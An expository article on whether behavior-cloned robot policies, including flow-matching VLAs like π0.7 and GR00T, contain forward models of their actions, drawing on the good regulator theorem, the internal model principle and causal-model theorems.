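# Whether behavior-cloned robot policies learn forward models of their own actions

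## Cloned robot policies, flow-matching action heads and forward models

Behavior cloning teaches a robot by example. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the readings. The resulting policy is a function that turns the robot's observations and instruction into an action or a distribution over actions. Many of the robot models that now fold laundry and clear kitchen counters learned largely this way.

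This training does not score the network on what its actions do. A cloned policy that reaches for a cup has learned that people in such scenes reach, but researchers disagree about whether it also encodes that a clumsy reach will knock the cup over. Some argue that any agent needs some model of consequences to act competently in a changing world, so a good enough policy must have acquired one, while the lookup view holds that a cloned policy finds the training scene most similar to the present one and returns the action stored with it. Part of the difficulty is that "the policy has a model of what its actions do" can mean at least four things, and people often take evidence for a weak reading as evidence for a strong one.

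### From demonstrations to a running policy

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard formulation. A demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions, $o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1$ and so on, recorded during a task $g$. Write $h_t$ for everything up to and including observation $o_t$. Behavior cloning looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that maximize

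$$\sum_{(h_t,\, g,\, a_t)} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g),$$

which is the total log-probability that the policy assigns to the actions the demonstrators took. In the plainest version the network outputs a single action and training minimizes its squared distance from the demonstrated one. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, call the result a regression policy.

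The recording includes the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, but the cloning loss never uses it as a target. It appears only as part of the input to the following example. Zhu builds a second dataset from the same trajectories, with $(h_t, a_t)$ as the input and $o_{t+1}$ as the target. A network trained on that dataset would predict the consequences of actions. The two kinds of training can therefore use the same data and differ only in what the network is trained to predict.

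A cloned policy also meets different situations in use than in training, because it learns from histories the demonstrators produced but runs on histories its own actions produce. A small error can lead it into situations the demonstrators rarely encountered, where its next error is likely to be larger. Because the loss measures agreement with the demonstrators, cloning has no explicit mechanism for doing better than they did.

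Most current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the policy predicts a sequence of actions from the latest few observations, the robot carries out the first part, and the policy predicts again from fresh observations. The predicted sequence and the executed part can have different lengths, each chosen separately (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). The policy in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) generates 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them. Most of its robots run at 50 steps a second, so on those robots each chunk covers one second and a new chunk takes over after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In between, a simple controller keeps the joints on course, but the learned policy makes no correction.

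A coherent action chunk is weaker evidence of a forward model than it may seem. Suppose step 5 closes the gripper on a cup and step 20 raises the gripper. Step 20 makes sense only if the gripper is holding the cup by then, and the policy generated that step before any camera could confirm the grasp. The policy may therefore appear to have predicted that the grasp would succeed. But the demonstrator's recording had the same two movements in the same order, so the policy could have copied the sequence without representing why one movement follows the other.

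These reactive policies act on current or recent observations without searching over imagined futures. An earlier planning method had modeled observations and actions jointly. Chi and colleagues deliberately dropped future observations from the output, which made generation faster and, by their account, the actions more accurate.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model trained to output robot actions directly. The pretrained network in π0.7, called the backbone, has about 4 billion parameters. A second network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to generate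 the action chunk. π0.7 takes as input up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the joint positions, and a prompt that may contain an instruction such as "open the fridge door".

A VLA's pretrained backbone may also supply knowledge about the consequences of actions. As Zhu notes of language models, internet text is full of descriptions of what happens when somebody does something. Even if robot demonstrations taught it nothing about pushing, a VLA might have learned from pretraining that cups near the edges of tables fall. Whether such knowledge affects the robot's actions is a separate question. Zhu judges that VLAs trained on action-labeled demonstrations still do not explicitly model how the environment responds to actions.

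Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA among the companies that use VLAs. The two model families that come up most often in discussions of flow-matching action heads are Physical Intelligence's π series and NVIDIA's GR00T, which is for humanoid robots. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025, π\*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. On October 13, 2026, it announced a beta service through which outside developers can fine-tune and run its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 for early access in April and describes the model's action component as a flow-matching transformer that models a chunk of actions.

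Not all of these models are cloned policies, if the term means policies trained by behavior cloning with no reward and no loss on predicted future observations. Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6 with reinforcement learning, which uses reward. NVIDIA added a world-modeling objective to N1's flow-matching loss for GR00T N1.5, so whether GR00T is an example of pure imitation depends on the version.

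π0.7 is a borderline case. Its action loss is an approximate version of the cloning loss above, but Ai and colleagues also trained it on failed episodes and on the behavior of earlier models, including ones that had learned by reinforcement. Labels in the prompt mark each episode's speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the segment. At run time the operators always request quality 5 and no mistakes. Information about how things turned out thus does enter the training, as an input from which the network predicts actions. The network never has to predict the outcome itself.

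### What a flow-matching head computes

A flow-matching action head turns random noise into an action chunk by following a learned velocity field, given the observation. It starts with a chunk of random numbers. From that chunk and the backbone's activations, the head computes a direction in which to change all the numbers together, moves the chunk a small step in that direction, and repeats. After a few rounds, the numbers describe a motion that a demonstrator might have made. π0.7 uses five rounds, and Pan and colleagues used nine in most of their experiments. For training, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk with noise in a random proportion and penalize errors in the head's prediction of the direction from the noise to the chunk. The exact solution to this objective is important for assessing the claim that such policies only memorize.

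Flow time is the variable that tracks progress from noise to action, and it is unrelated to time in the world. Its direction is a convention. Pan and colleagues count from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action, while Gao and colleagues count down from 1 to 0. Halfway through the flow, all 50 steps of the chunk are half noise. This does not mean that the robot has carried out 25 of them, or that the chunk is a forecast of a half-finished task. World time appears in the output as a command's position within the chunk, but the head refines all the commands in the same rounds, from the first instant to the last.

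In a flow-matching head, "velocity" is the rate at which a list of commands changes as noise is removed from it. Together with "field" and "integration", the term can wrongly suggest that the head simulates the physics of the arm and the cup. Chi and colleagues describe the procedure in diffusion heads, which are closely related, as iterative optimization. The procedure makes the chunk more probable under the distribution of demonstrated actions, without scoring any predicted outcome. The word "optimization" can wrongly suggest that the policy tries out an action, checks the result and improves it.

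A flow head always produces the same chunk for a given observation and starting noise, so its extra rounds of computation add no new information about the scene. They may not add much skill either. Pan and colleagues compared flow heads with regression policies of the same architecture on 28 common benchmarks and found that flow won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision. Randomizing the starting noise also made little difference. The success rate on a block-pushing task was 0.97 with either random noise or noise fixed at zero, and on a tool-hanging task it was 0.80 with random noise and 0.78 with zero noise. These results give little reason to think that iteration itself provides a grasp of consequences that regression lacks. The network that computes the velocity may still represent the consequences of an action, such as where a cup will end up,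 but the form of the head doesn't show whether it does.

### Predicting what a push will do

A forward model predicts the next state or observation from the current one and a specified action. For example, if a cup is 20 centimeters from the right-hand edge of a table and a robot's gripper is just to its left, a forward model predicts that a 5-centimeter push will move the cup 5 centimeters to the right and that a 30-centimeter push will knock it onto the floor. An inverse model predicts the action that leads from the current state to a desired next state. Given the same scene and a picture of the cup 5 centimeters further right, it outputs the 5-centimeter push. Both terms come from research on motor control by Jordan and Rumelhart and by Miall and Wolpert.

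Robotics researchers more often use the term "world model", but Zhu observes that it is applied to many kinds of model, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. The term "forward model" is narrower and means an estimate of the transition function, which gives the true probability of each next state given each state and action.

There is a third kind of prediction that people easily mistake for a forward model. An on-policy prediction concerns what will happen if the policy goes on acting as it does, with no alternative considered: "in a second the cup will be on the coaster". Zhu's notation makes the relation exact. The joint probability of an action and the next observation is the policy's probability of the action times the forward model's probability of the observation given that action. Summing over actions gives the on-policy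 prediction:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a, g).$$

An on-policy prediction averages over the actions the policy might take, so it can hide differences in their effects. Suppose the policy pushes a cup gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time. If gentle pushes never topple the cup and hard ones always do, the chance of a fall is 10%. The chance is the same if every push, gentle or hard, has a 10% chance of toppling it. A perfect on-policy predictor outputs the same number in both cases, although pushing gently would help only in the first. If the policy never pushes hard, its on-policy predictions can be perfect without containing any information about what hard pushes do.

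π0.7 shows how these pieces can come apart in a real machine. Besides words, the policy can take as input a picture of the scene as it should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues remark that with such a picture the policy's job essentially becomes an inverse dynamics problem, and that the model then trains significantly faster. At run time a separate image-generating network supplies the picture. The company calls that network a world model, but its inputs are the current observation, the instruction and the quality labels, with no robot action among them. The system as a whole contains a generator of desired futures and something close to an inverse model, and neither has the form of a forward model.

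### Four things "it has a forward model" can mean

The weakest of the four claims is that a forward model is recoverable, meaning that an outside analyst can compute one from the policy's choices alone. Suppose a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as input and acts to achieve it, gives a short push when the goal is the cup on the coaster and a longer push when the goal is the cup at the edge. After enough requests, the analyst can write down where each push leads, assuming the policy is competent. Theorems from the last few years about capable agents reach conclusions of this type. But a printed list pairing goals with pushes would support the same inference, and the list predicts nothing when a robot reads off a line, so the prediction takes place in the analyst's calculation.

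A forward model, or a mere prediction, is decodable if someone can read it from the policy's internal activations, usually with a probe, which is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from them. For example, a probe might report, before the arm moves, where the cup will be in one second. That would be informative, but it wouldn't show that the policy computes the cup's future position. The activations may hold only the cup's present position and the length of the coming push, which the probe then adds together. Even if the network does compute the prediction, later steps might not use it, in which case erasing it would not change any action.

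A prediction is action-conditional if it changes correctly when the specified action changes. The specified action can be any candidate action, whether or not the policy would take it. For the cup, the test is to specify a 30-centimeter push that the policy would never choose and see whether the readout moves from the coaster to the floor. An on-policy prediction can be perfectly decodable and still fail this test, because it covers only the actions the policy would take.

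A policy's architecture affects where a test for a forward model could succeed. A flow-matching head takes a noisy action chunk as one of its inputs, so an experimenter can insert a candidate push there; a regression policy has no such input. In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, the backbone's output stays fixed while the head runs repeatedly, so the backbone's activations are identical for every chunk the head might consider. Any action-conditional predictions in the backbone would therefore have to represent the outcomes of several pushes at once. Activations inside the head can vary with the inserted chunk, but they may encode only the chunk itself and not its predicted outcome.

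The strongest claim is that the policy uses the forward model, meaning that the model's predictions causally affect which action the policy outputs. Some robots meet this condition by construction. DINO-WM, one of the planners that Gao and colleagues survey, samples many action sequences, predicts the image features that each would lead to and favors the sequences that end nearest the goal. Without the predictions, it would have no basis for choosing. A cloned policy has no visible step like this, so experimenters have to intervene on the network to test whether it uses predictions. They would alter the internal prediction so that the activations represent a falling cup, while leaving the network's other information about the scene unchanged. If the push gets shorter, the prediction influenced the action. In practice, it is hard to change only the prediction, and an imprecise intervention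 could shorten the push for unrelated reasons.

Training a policy to predict can also affect how it learns to act, even if it doesn't use predictions afterwards. GR-1 is a world-action model, a policy trained to predict future observations as well as actions, but Gao and colleagues note that it needs only the action output when it runs. Retraining it without the video objective would test whether learning to predict had helped it learn to act, but not whether it uses predictions as it acts.

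Which of these claims holds also bears on whether an AI system might be conscious. Butlin, Long and colleagues published a list of indicators of consciousness in 2023 and updated it in 2025. One indicator is a form of embodiment in which the system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. A forward model that is merely recoverable from behavior would not satisfy this, because recovering it does not show that the system contains it. An on-policy prediction probably falls short as well, since a network can forecast its next camera image without representing how the image depends on its actions. An action-conditional forward model that steers the arm would satisfy the indicator. So, it seems, would one that only helped the network interpret incoming images, for instance by separating the cup's motion from the camera's, even if it did not influence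 the choice of action and so was not "used" in the sense above.

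## Must a good controller model what it controls? The older arguments and the reply from feedback

The argument over whether control requires a model goes back to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of regulation in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) complained that designers treated modeling as optional, and set out to prove that it was necessary. They meant the result to apply to brains as well as airport control towers.

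### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a system takes a state $s$ with some fixed probability. A regulator responds to that state with an event $r$, possibly chosen at random, and the two together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, illustrates this with a thermostat: $s$ is the temperature outside, $r$ is the heating or cooling, and $z$ is the temperature of the room. Regulation succeeds when the outcome is as predictable as possible, which means that its entropy is minimal:

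$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z).$$

Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it instead always chose the response whose outcome is more common overall (or either one, if they are equally common), the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. A regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes therefore never randomizes between responses that lead to different outcomes. In Harwood's example, which has three equally likely states, tossing a coin in one state leaves an entropy of 0.65 bits, and the right fixed response reduces it to zero. The regulator could still randomize between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest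 optimal regulator gives one response to each state, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

In the theorem, "model" means only the function $h$. A regression policy that receives the full state of the world would meet this standard before any training, because even a network with random weights returns one action per state. A table of stored actions would also meet it. The theorem therefore cannot help decide between the lookup view and the view that a policy encodes consequences.

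A controller can also achieve low entropy without succeeding in the ordinary sense. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty and would score very highly on Conant and Ashby's measure.

### Objections and repairs

Harwood points out that $h$ may return the same response in every state, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*. If a kitchen robot's only task is to end with its gripper closed, the command "close" works in every scene and brings the entropy to zero, so it counts as a model of the kitchen. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, attributes the problem to short horizons, because constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps.

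Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, uses a different counterexample, a regulator that receives the system's state and returns it unchanged. He also objects that Conant and Ashby gave their regulator direct access to the state, whereas real regulators work from data, as a robot works from camera images. His first repair assumes only that the state can be computed from the data. The original proof then shows that every simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the state and acts on the reconstruction alone. This equivalence covers only inputs and outputs, so a policy that maps pixels straight to commands could behave identically without reconstructing the state internally.

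If the data leave the state uncertain, Wentworth replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility. The posterior distribution (the probability of each state given the data) then takes the place of the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this work to partly random outcomes.

Wentworth adds a delay to force the regulator to contain a model. The regulator first receives data $X$ and stores a summary $M$. Later, more data $Y$ arrive and determine which task the regulator faces, and it has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as it can. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two values of $X$ imply different posteriors over the system's state, at least one task calls for different actions. Under these conditions $M$ must be the posterior, up to a relabeling. A minimal summary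 merges values of $X$ that give the same posterior, since the same strategy is best for all of them, but it must distinguish values that give different posteriors, since some task requires different actions for them.

A robot would be in this position if it looked over a counter, turned away, and only then received its instruction. If the instruction could be about the cup, the knife or the spill, the robot would need to store what it saw of each. This stored information would be an estimate of how things are, and would amount to a forward model only if the unknown state included facts about how objects respond to being moved, such as how slippery the cup is.

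Cloned policies also fall short of Wentworth's conditions. The cloning loss doesn't penalize a network for storing more than it needs, and nothing guarantees that the network acts optimally. The argument could instead be applied to training, with the demonstrations as $X$, the network's weights as $M$ and each new scene as $Y$. The weights would then have to summarize what the demonstrator would do, because that determines the training score in behavior cloning. This would still leave open whether predicting the demonstrator requires predicting what happens to the cup.

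Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan and change what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state $x$, its environment has a state $y$, and the two affect each other at each step through actions and sensor readings. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set $R$ that the coupled system never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state:

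$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}.$$

When a thermostat is in its heating state, the belief attributed to it is that the room is at one of the temperatures that can occur in that state while regulation lasts. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new set of possible environment states includes every state consistent with the old set, the action and the reading. The proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time and allows for sensors that reveal only part of the environment.

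The result holds for every good regulator because the model may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door even though it has only one state and no sensors, so an observer can attribute to it the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in $R$. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in. The beliefs an observer attributes to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model.

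The attributed model is also weaker than a forward model recoverable from behavior, because Virgo and colleagues' observer must already have the transition function to interpret the agent. This kind of interpretation fits a cloned policy that keeps a cup on a table, but it also fits a raised rim around the table.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a sharper result, the internal model principle. Francis and Wonham (1976) proved a version for linear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Their controller must follow a reference signal, such as a moving target, or cancel a disturbance, such as a steady wind, even when the parameters of the controlled machine (the plant) change slightly. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) likewise defines robust regulation as success despite both disturbances and changes inside the plant. Francis and Wonham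 showed that such a controller must use feedback of the quantity it regulates, and that the feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the reference and disturbance signals.

A cup on a slightly tilted table shows what this requires. Let $s$ be the cup's position and $g$ the goal, both in centimeters. A push of length $a$ moves the cup by $ka$, and the tilt makes it slide a further distance $d$ at every step:

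$$s' = s + ka + d.$$

The first controller pushes the cup in proportion to the remaining error, $a = w(g - s)$. If the cup settles, it settles where each push balances the slide, which leaves an error of $-d/(wk)$. With $w = 0.5$, $k = 1$ and $d = 1$, the cup settles 2 centimeters past the goal.

Now add a memory. Let $I$ be the running total of past errors and let

$$a = w(g - s) + vI.$$

The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the cup settles, it settles at the goal. The remaining command is then $vI = -d/k$, which cancels the slide. With $w = 0.5$ and $v = 0.1$, the cup settles for every $k$ between 0 and 4. This is integral control. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the integrator as a familiar example of an internal model. The running total stays constant when the error is zero, just as the disturbance stays constant from step to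 step. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, the controller would need an internal oscillator of the same frequency.

The integrator copies the behavior of the disturbance but does not represent the effects of pushing. The same controller works whether a 1-centimeter push moves the cup 1 centimeter ($k = 1$) or 3 ($k = 3$). Its stored total is the same for a slide of 1 with $k = 1$ as for a slide of 3 with $k = 3$, since both require a command of $-1$. No quantity in the controller predicts where a 5-centimeter push would leave the cup.

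A policy that acts on a single camera frame cannot do even this if the tilt is too slight to see. When the cup is at the goal, the image is the same whatever the slide, so the policy outputs the same command on every table, but the command needed to hold the cup in place, $-d/k$, differs between tables. A policy that receives a few seconds of history could in principle estimate the slide from how the cup has been moving. Nayebi proves a related, more general result that when the state is only partly observable, performing well across enough prediction tasks requires memory that distinguishes histories with different futures.

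Some of the assumptions behind the principle fit robots badly. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) states the assumptions of Wonham's more abstract version. The source of the disturbances must evolve on its own, unaffected by the controller. This is true of a tilted table but not of a person who reacts to the robot. The controller must also be able to run without input once it reaches its target. Baltieri and colleagues note that noise can break this condition. If the target allows some margin of error and random bumps keep moving the cup, the controller has to keep reacting to hold the cup within the margin.

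They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that, once regulation succeeds, each state of the outside source occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without this assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The controller's state tracks, in simplified form, how the whole system evolves while this particular controller is running. In that respect it resembles an on-policy prediction more than a model of what actions do, because no alternative action is considered.

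### The case for feedback

Conant and Ashby knew that many regulators react only to errors, and they called this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior". Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A center in its brain produces heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The cow's skin detects the cold air earlier, so the cow produces heat before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby thought this ability to act on causes distinguished advanced regulators. Defenders of feedback reply that errors are often small, and that correcting them may be easier than predicting them.

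Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for this in robotics. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991) he argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that senses its surroundings often enough can consult them directly, without having to keep a stored model up to date. He built mobile robots in layers that connected sensing to action. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it off to explore, all without a central map of the world. Richens and colleagues argue that general agents do need world models. They grant that the success of recent policies trained without explicit models, including several for robots, has largely supported Brooks, but they add that such policies may have learned implicit models.

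The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar argument in 1995 about the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. In the real governor, the arms and the engine influence each other continuously, without this sequence of steps. Van Gelder argued that differential equations describe this relationship better than the concept of representation does.

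The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the angle varies with the speed and the valve depends on it. When the engine runs steadily, the angle also carries information about the load, because a heavier load leaves the engine turning slightly slower, with the arms lower and the valve wider open. Similarly, the proportional controller on the tilted table comes to rest with an error.

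Bechtel's reply seems right, but it concerns only what the engine is doing now. An observer could read the speed or the load from the arms, but no part of the governor indicates what would happen if the valve opened further. An engineer would have to work that out from the physics of the engine. So a device can represent the state of what it controls without having a forward model of it.

### How exact the task is, and how often the policy can look

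The disagreement is easier to judge with the tilt removed, so that $s' = s + ka$ and the controller is again $a = w(g - s)$. Each push then multiplies the error by $1 - wk$. The error shrinks whenever this factor is between $-1$ and 1, so $w = 0.5$ works for every $k$ between 0 and 4. If the cup starts 8 centimeters short of the coaster and $k = 1$, the errors after the next three pushes are 4, 2 and 1 centimeters. If the cup is slippery and $k = 3$, the first push sends it 4 centimeters past the coaster, and the errors are $-4$, 2 and $-1$. The same rule works for both cups without representing how they differ.

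An analyst who knows that this controller eventually succeeds, and who knows the form of the dynamics, can conclude only that $k$ is less than 4. If the controller has to succeed in a single push, then $1 - wk$ must be zero and $w$ must equal $1/k$. The analyst can then read off $k = 2$ exactly. Between these extremes, the fewer pushes the task allows, the more the controller's success reveals:

| Pushes allowed | Values of $k$ for which $w = 0.5$ removes at least 90% of the error |
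|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.07 to 2.93 |
| 10 | 0.41 to 3.59 |
| No limit | anything between 0 and 4 |

How much a policy must encode about the effects of its actions therefore depends on how exacting the task is and how much feedback the policy gets. Brooks's position is strongest in the bottom row of the table, while Conant and Ashby's intuition about causes, though not their theorem, is strongest in the top row. Robot policies fall in between. A policy that carries out each action chunk without new observations has fewer chances to correct itself than one that observes before every movement.

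A task is also more demanding when the robot cannot undo its mistakes. If the table ends 3 centimeters beyond the coaster, the slippery cup in the example falls off on the first push, and later feedback cannot help. From 8 centimeters away, $w = 0.5$ is safe only if $k$ is at most 2.75. A controller with $w = 0.1$ is safe for $k$ up to 13.75, but when $k = 1$ it needs 20 pushes to bring the cup within a centimeter of the coaster, compared with 3 for $w = 0.5$. A smaller $w$ can therefore substitute for knowledge of $k$, but the task takes longer.

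Even the controller that succeeds in one push makes no prediction, because it is an inverse model that only multiplies a distance by 0.5. The analyst gets a forward model only by combining $w$ with the formula $s' = s + ka$. In the cup example, a single number, $k$, governs every push, so one exactly judged push reveals it. Richens and colleagues study environments where no formula links the effects of different actions, so seeing the best action chosen does not reveal how likely it was to work. They prove that a policy in such environments can be optimal for every one-step goal and still put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

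A controller can also have the right value of $w$ without being able to find it. An engineer could have set it, or a cloned policy could have copied it from a demonstrator who knew the cup. If oiling the table then raises $k$ from 2 to 3, the copied rule still brings the cup to the coaster eventually, but the first push overshoots by half the original distance. To succeed in one push on both tables, the policy would need to use $w = 1/2$ on the dry one and $w = 1/3$ on the oiled one, and have some way to tell which table it was facing.

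## The argument that adapting to changed conditions requires a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture and training. The oiled table is a simple example of such a change. The paper presents the result as a more precise good regulator theorem. The result avoids the objection that defeated the original theorem, because a constant response cannot remain good when conditions change enough to make a different response better.

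### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. For example, a network for a cup under a kitchen tap could have two variables, whether the tap has been running and whether the cup is full, with one arrow from the first to the second. The probability that the tap has been running is 0.5. If it has, the cup is full with probability 0.9. If it hasn't, the cup is full with probability 0.3, because someone may have filled it elsewhere.

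The probability of any complete situation is the product of the entries in the tables, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable $i$:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

The cup is therefore full 60% of the time, and a person who finds it full should put the probability that the tap has been running at 0.75. But if they fill the cup from a jug, the full cup is no longer evidence about the tap, and the probability stays at 0.5. Filling the cup is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{cup} = \text{full})$. In the network, it replaces the cup's table with a fixed value and leaves the other tables alone. A network with the arrow reversed could match every statistic a passive observer might collect, but it would wrongly predict that filling the cup from a jug raises the probability that the tap has been running to 0.75.

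A causal influence diagram adds an agent's decision to the network, along with a utility that the agent tries to maximize. Suppose a monitor can see neither the tap nor the cup, and has to report the cup as "full" or "empty". It scores 1 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong. Arrows run from the cup and the report to the score. If the monitor had a camera pointed at the tap, another arrow would run from the tap to the report. The monitor's regret is the best achievable expected score minus its own expected score.

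Richens and Everitt represent changed conditions as local interventions, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$. The function can set a fixed value, as in emptying every cup, or shift the existing one, as in moving every object 5 centimeters to the right. It cannot depend on any other variable, so the definition makes sense whichever way the causal arrows point. A mixture of interventions is a random choice among several, with chosen probabilities. Mixtures can produce any distribution over the existing variables, but they cannot add a new variable to the kitchen. The theorems also do not cover changes in what counts as success.

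### The three theorems

The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not influence any variable that affects the utility. The monitor satisfies this assumption because its report does not affect the cup. The second, domain dependence, is that no single policy is best under every distribution of the environment. A monitor that could see the cup would violate this assumption, since reporting what it saw would always be best and would require no knowledge of taps.

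Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. Suppose an analyst knows the relevant variables, the utility function, and the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, the analyst can then compute the arrows and probabilities of the whole causal network over the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables that the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so never changes which decision is best.

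Theorem 2 relaxes perfection to a regret bound. For every shift $\sigma$, the agent's policy $\pi_\sigma$ must come within $\delta$ of the best expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

The analyst can then recover each probability in the network with an error that is zero when $\delta = 0$ and grows linearly with $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The recovered diagram may omit some arrows that represent weak effects, but it contains no false arrows.

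Theorem 3 is the converse of Theorem 2. Given the exact network, one can compute an optimal policy for every shift and for any utility that depends on the network's variables, which was already well known. If the probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows linearly with the error. Together, the two theorems make good performance under all these shifts informationally equivalent to an approximate causal model.

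### Finding where the decision flips

The proof works by finding conditions under which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. In Richens and Everitt's worked example, an agent with no observations makes a binary decision whose value depends on two hidden binary variables. The monitor example is slightly simpler because its score depends directly on only one of the two variables. Its probabilities for the cup come from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).

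The analyst first asks what the monitor would report if someone kept the tap off. The monitor reports "empty", which shows only that the cup is empty at least half of the time. The analyst then mixes this intervention with one that makes "empty" certainly wrong, filling the cup from a jug. Someone keeps the tap off with probability $q$ and otherwise fills the cup. The best report is "empty" at $q = 1$ and "full" at $q = 0$. The expected score of each report is linear in $q$, so the two reports are equally good at exactly one value, $q^*$.

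Let $\Delta$ be the advantage of reporting "full" over "empty" when the tap is off, and $\Delta'$ its advantage when the cup has been filled. At the flip,

$$q^*\Delta + (1 - q^*)\Delta' = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Delta'\left(1 - \frac{1}{q^*}\right).$$

The analyst knows the scoring rule, so $\Delta' = 1$. They find $q^*$ by trying many random values of $q$ and counting how often the monitor answers "full". The monitor's answer flips at $q^* = 5/7$, which gives $\Delta = -0.4$. If the cup is empty with probability $p$ when the tap is off, then $\Delta = (1 - p) - p$, so $p = 0.7$.

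Two more flips complete the network:

| Condition | Mixed with | Report flips at | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap kept off | filling the cup | $q = 5/7$ | The cup is empty with probability 0.7 |
| Tap kept on | emptying the cup | $q = 5/9$ | The cup is full with probability 0.9 |
| Tap left alone | emptying the cup | $q = 5/6$ | The cup is full with probability 0.6 |

The first two rows show that the tap affects the cup, since the cup is full with probability 0.3 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The third row gives the probability $t$ that the tap has been running, because $0.9t + 0.3(1 - t) = 0.6$ only if $t = 0.5$. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back through their causes.

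Allowing the monitor some regret makes the point at which it changes its report less exact. If the monitor may fall 0.05 short of the best expected score, it can change its report anywhere between $q = 0.68$ and $q = 0.75$, and the analyst's estimate of 0.7 can come out between 0.67 and 0.74. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the estimate's range, to between 0.64 and 0.78.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with a binary decision and two binary hidden variables. They chose the probabilities, the utility function and the direction of the arrow at random. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, whereas guessing the direction would succeed half the time. The simulated agent was a program, not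 a trained network. It computed the best decision from the true environment and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the bound. The simulation therefore shows that the procedure still works when the agent makes mistakes, but it is not evidence about what networks learn.

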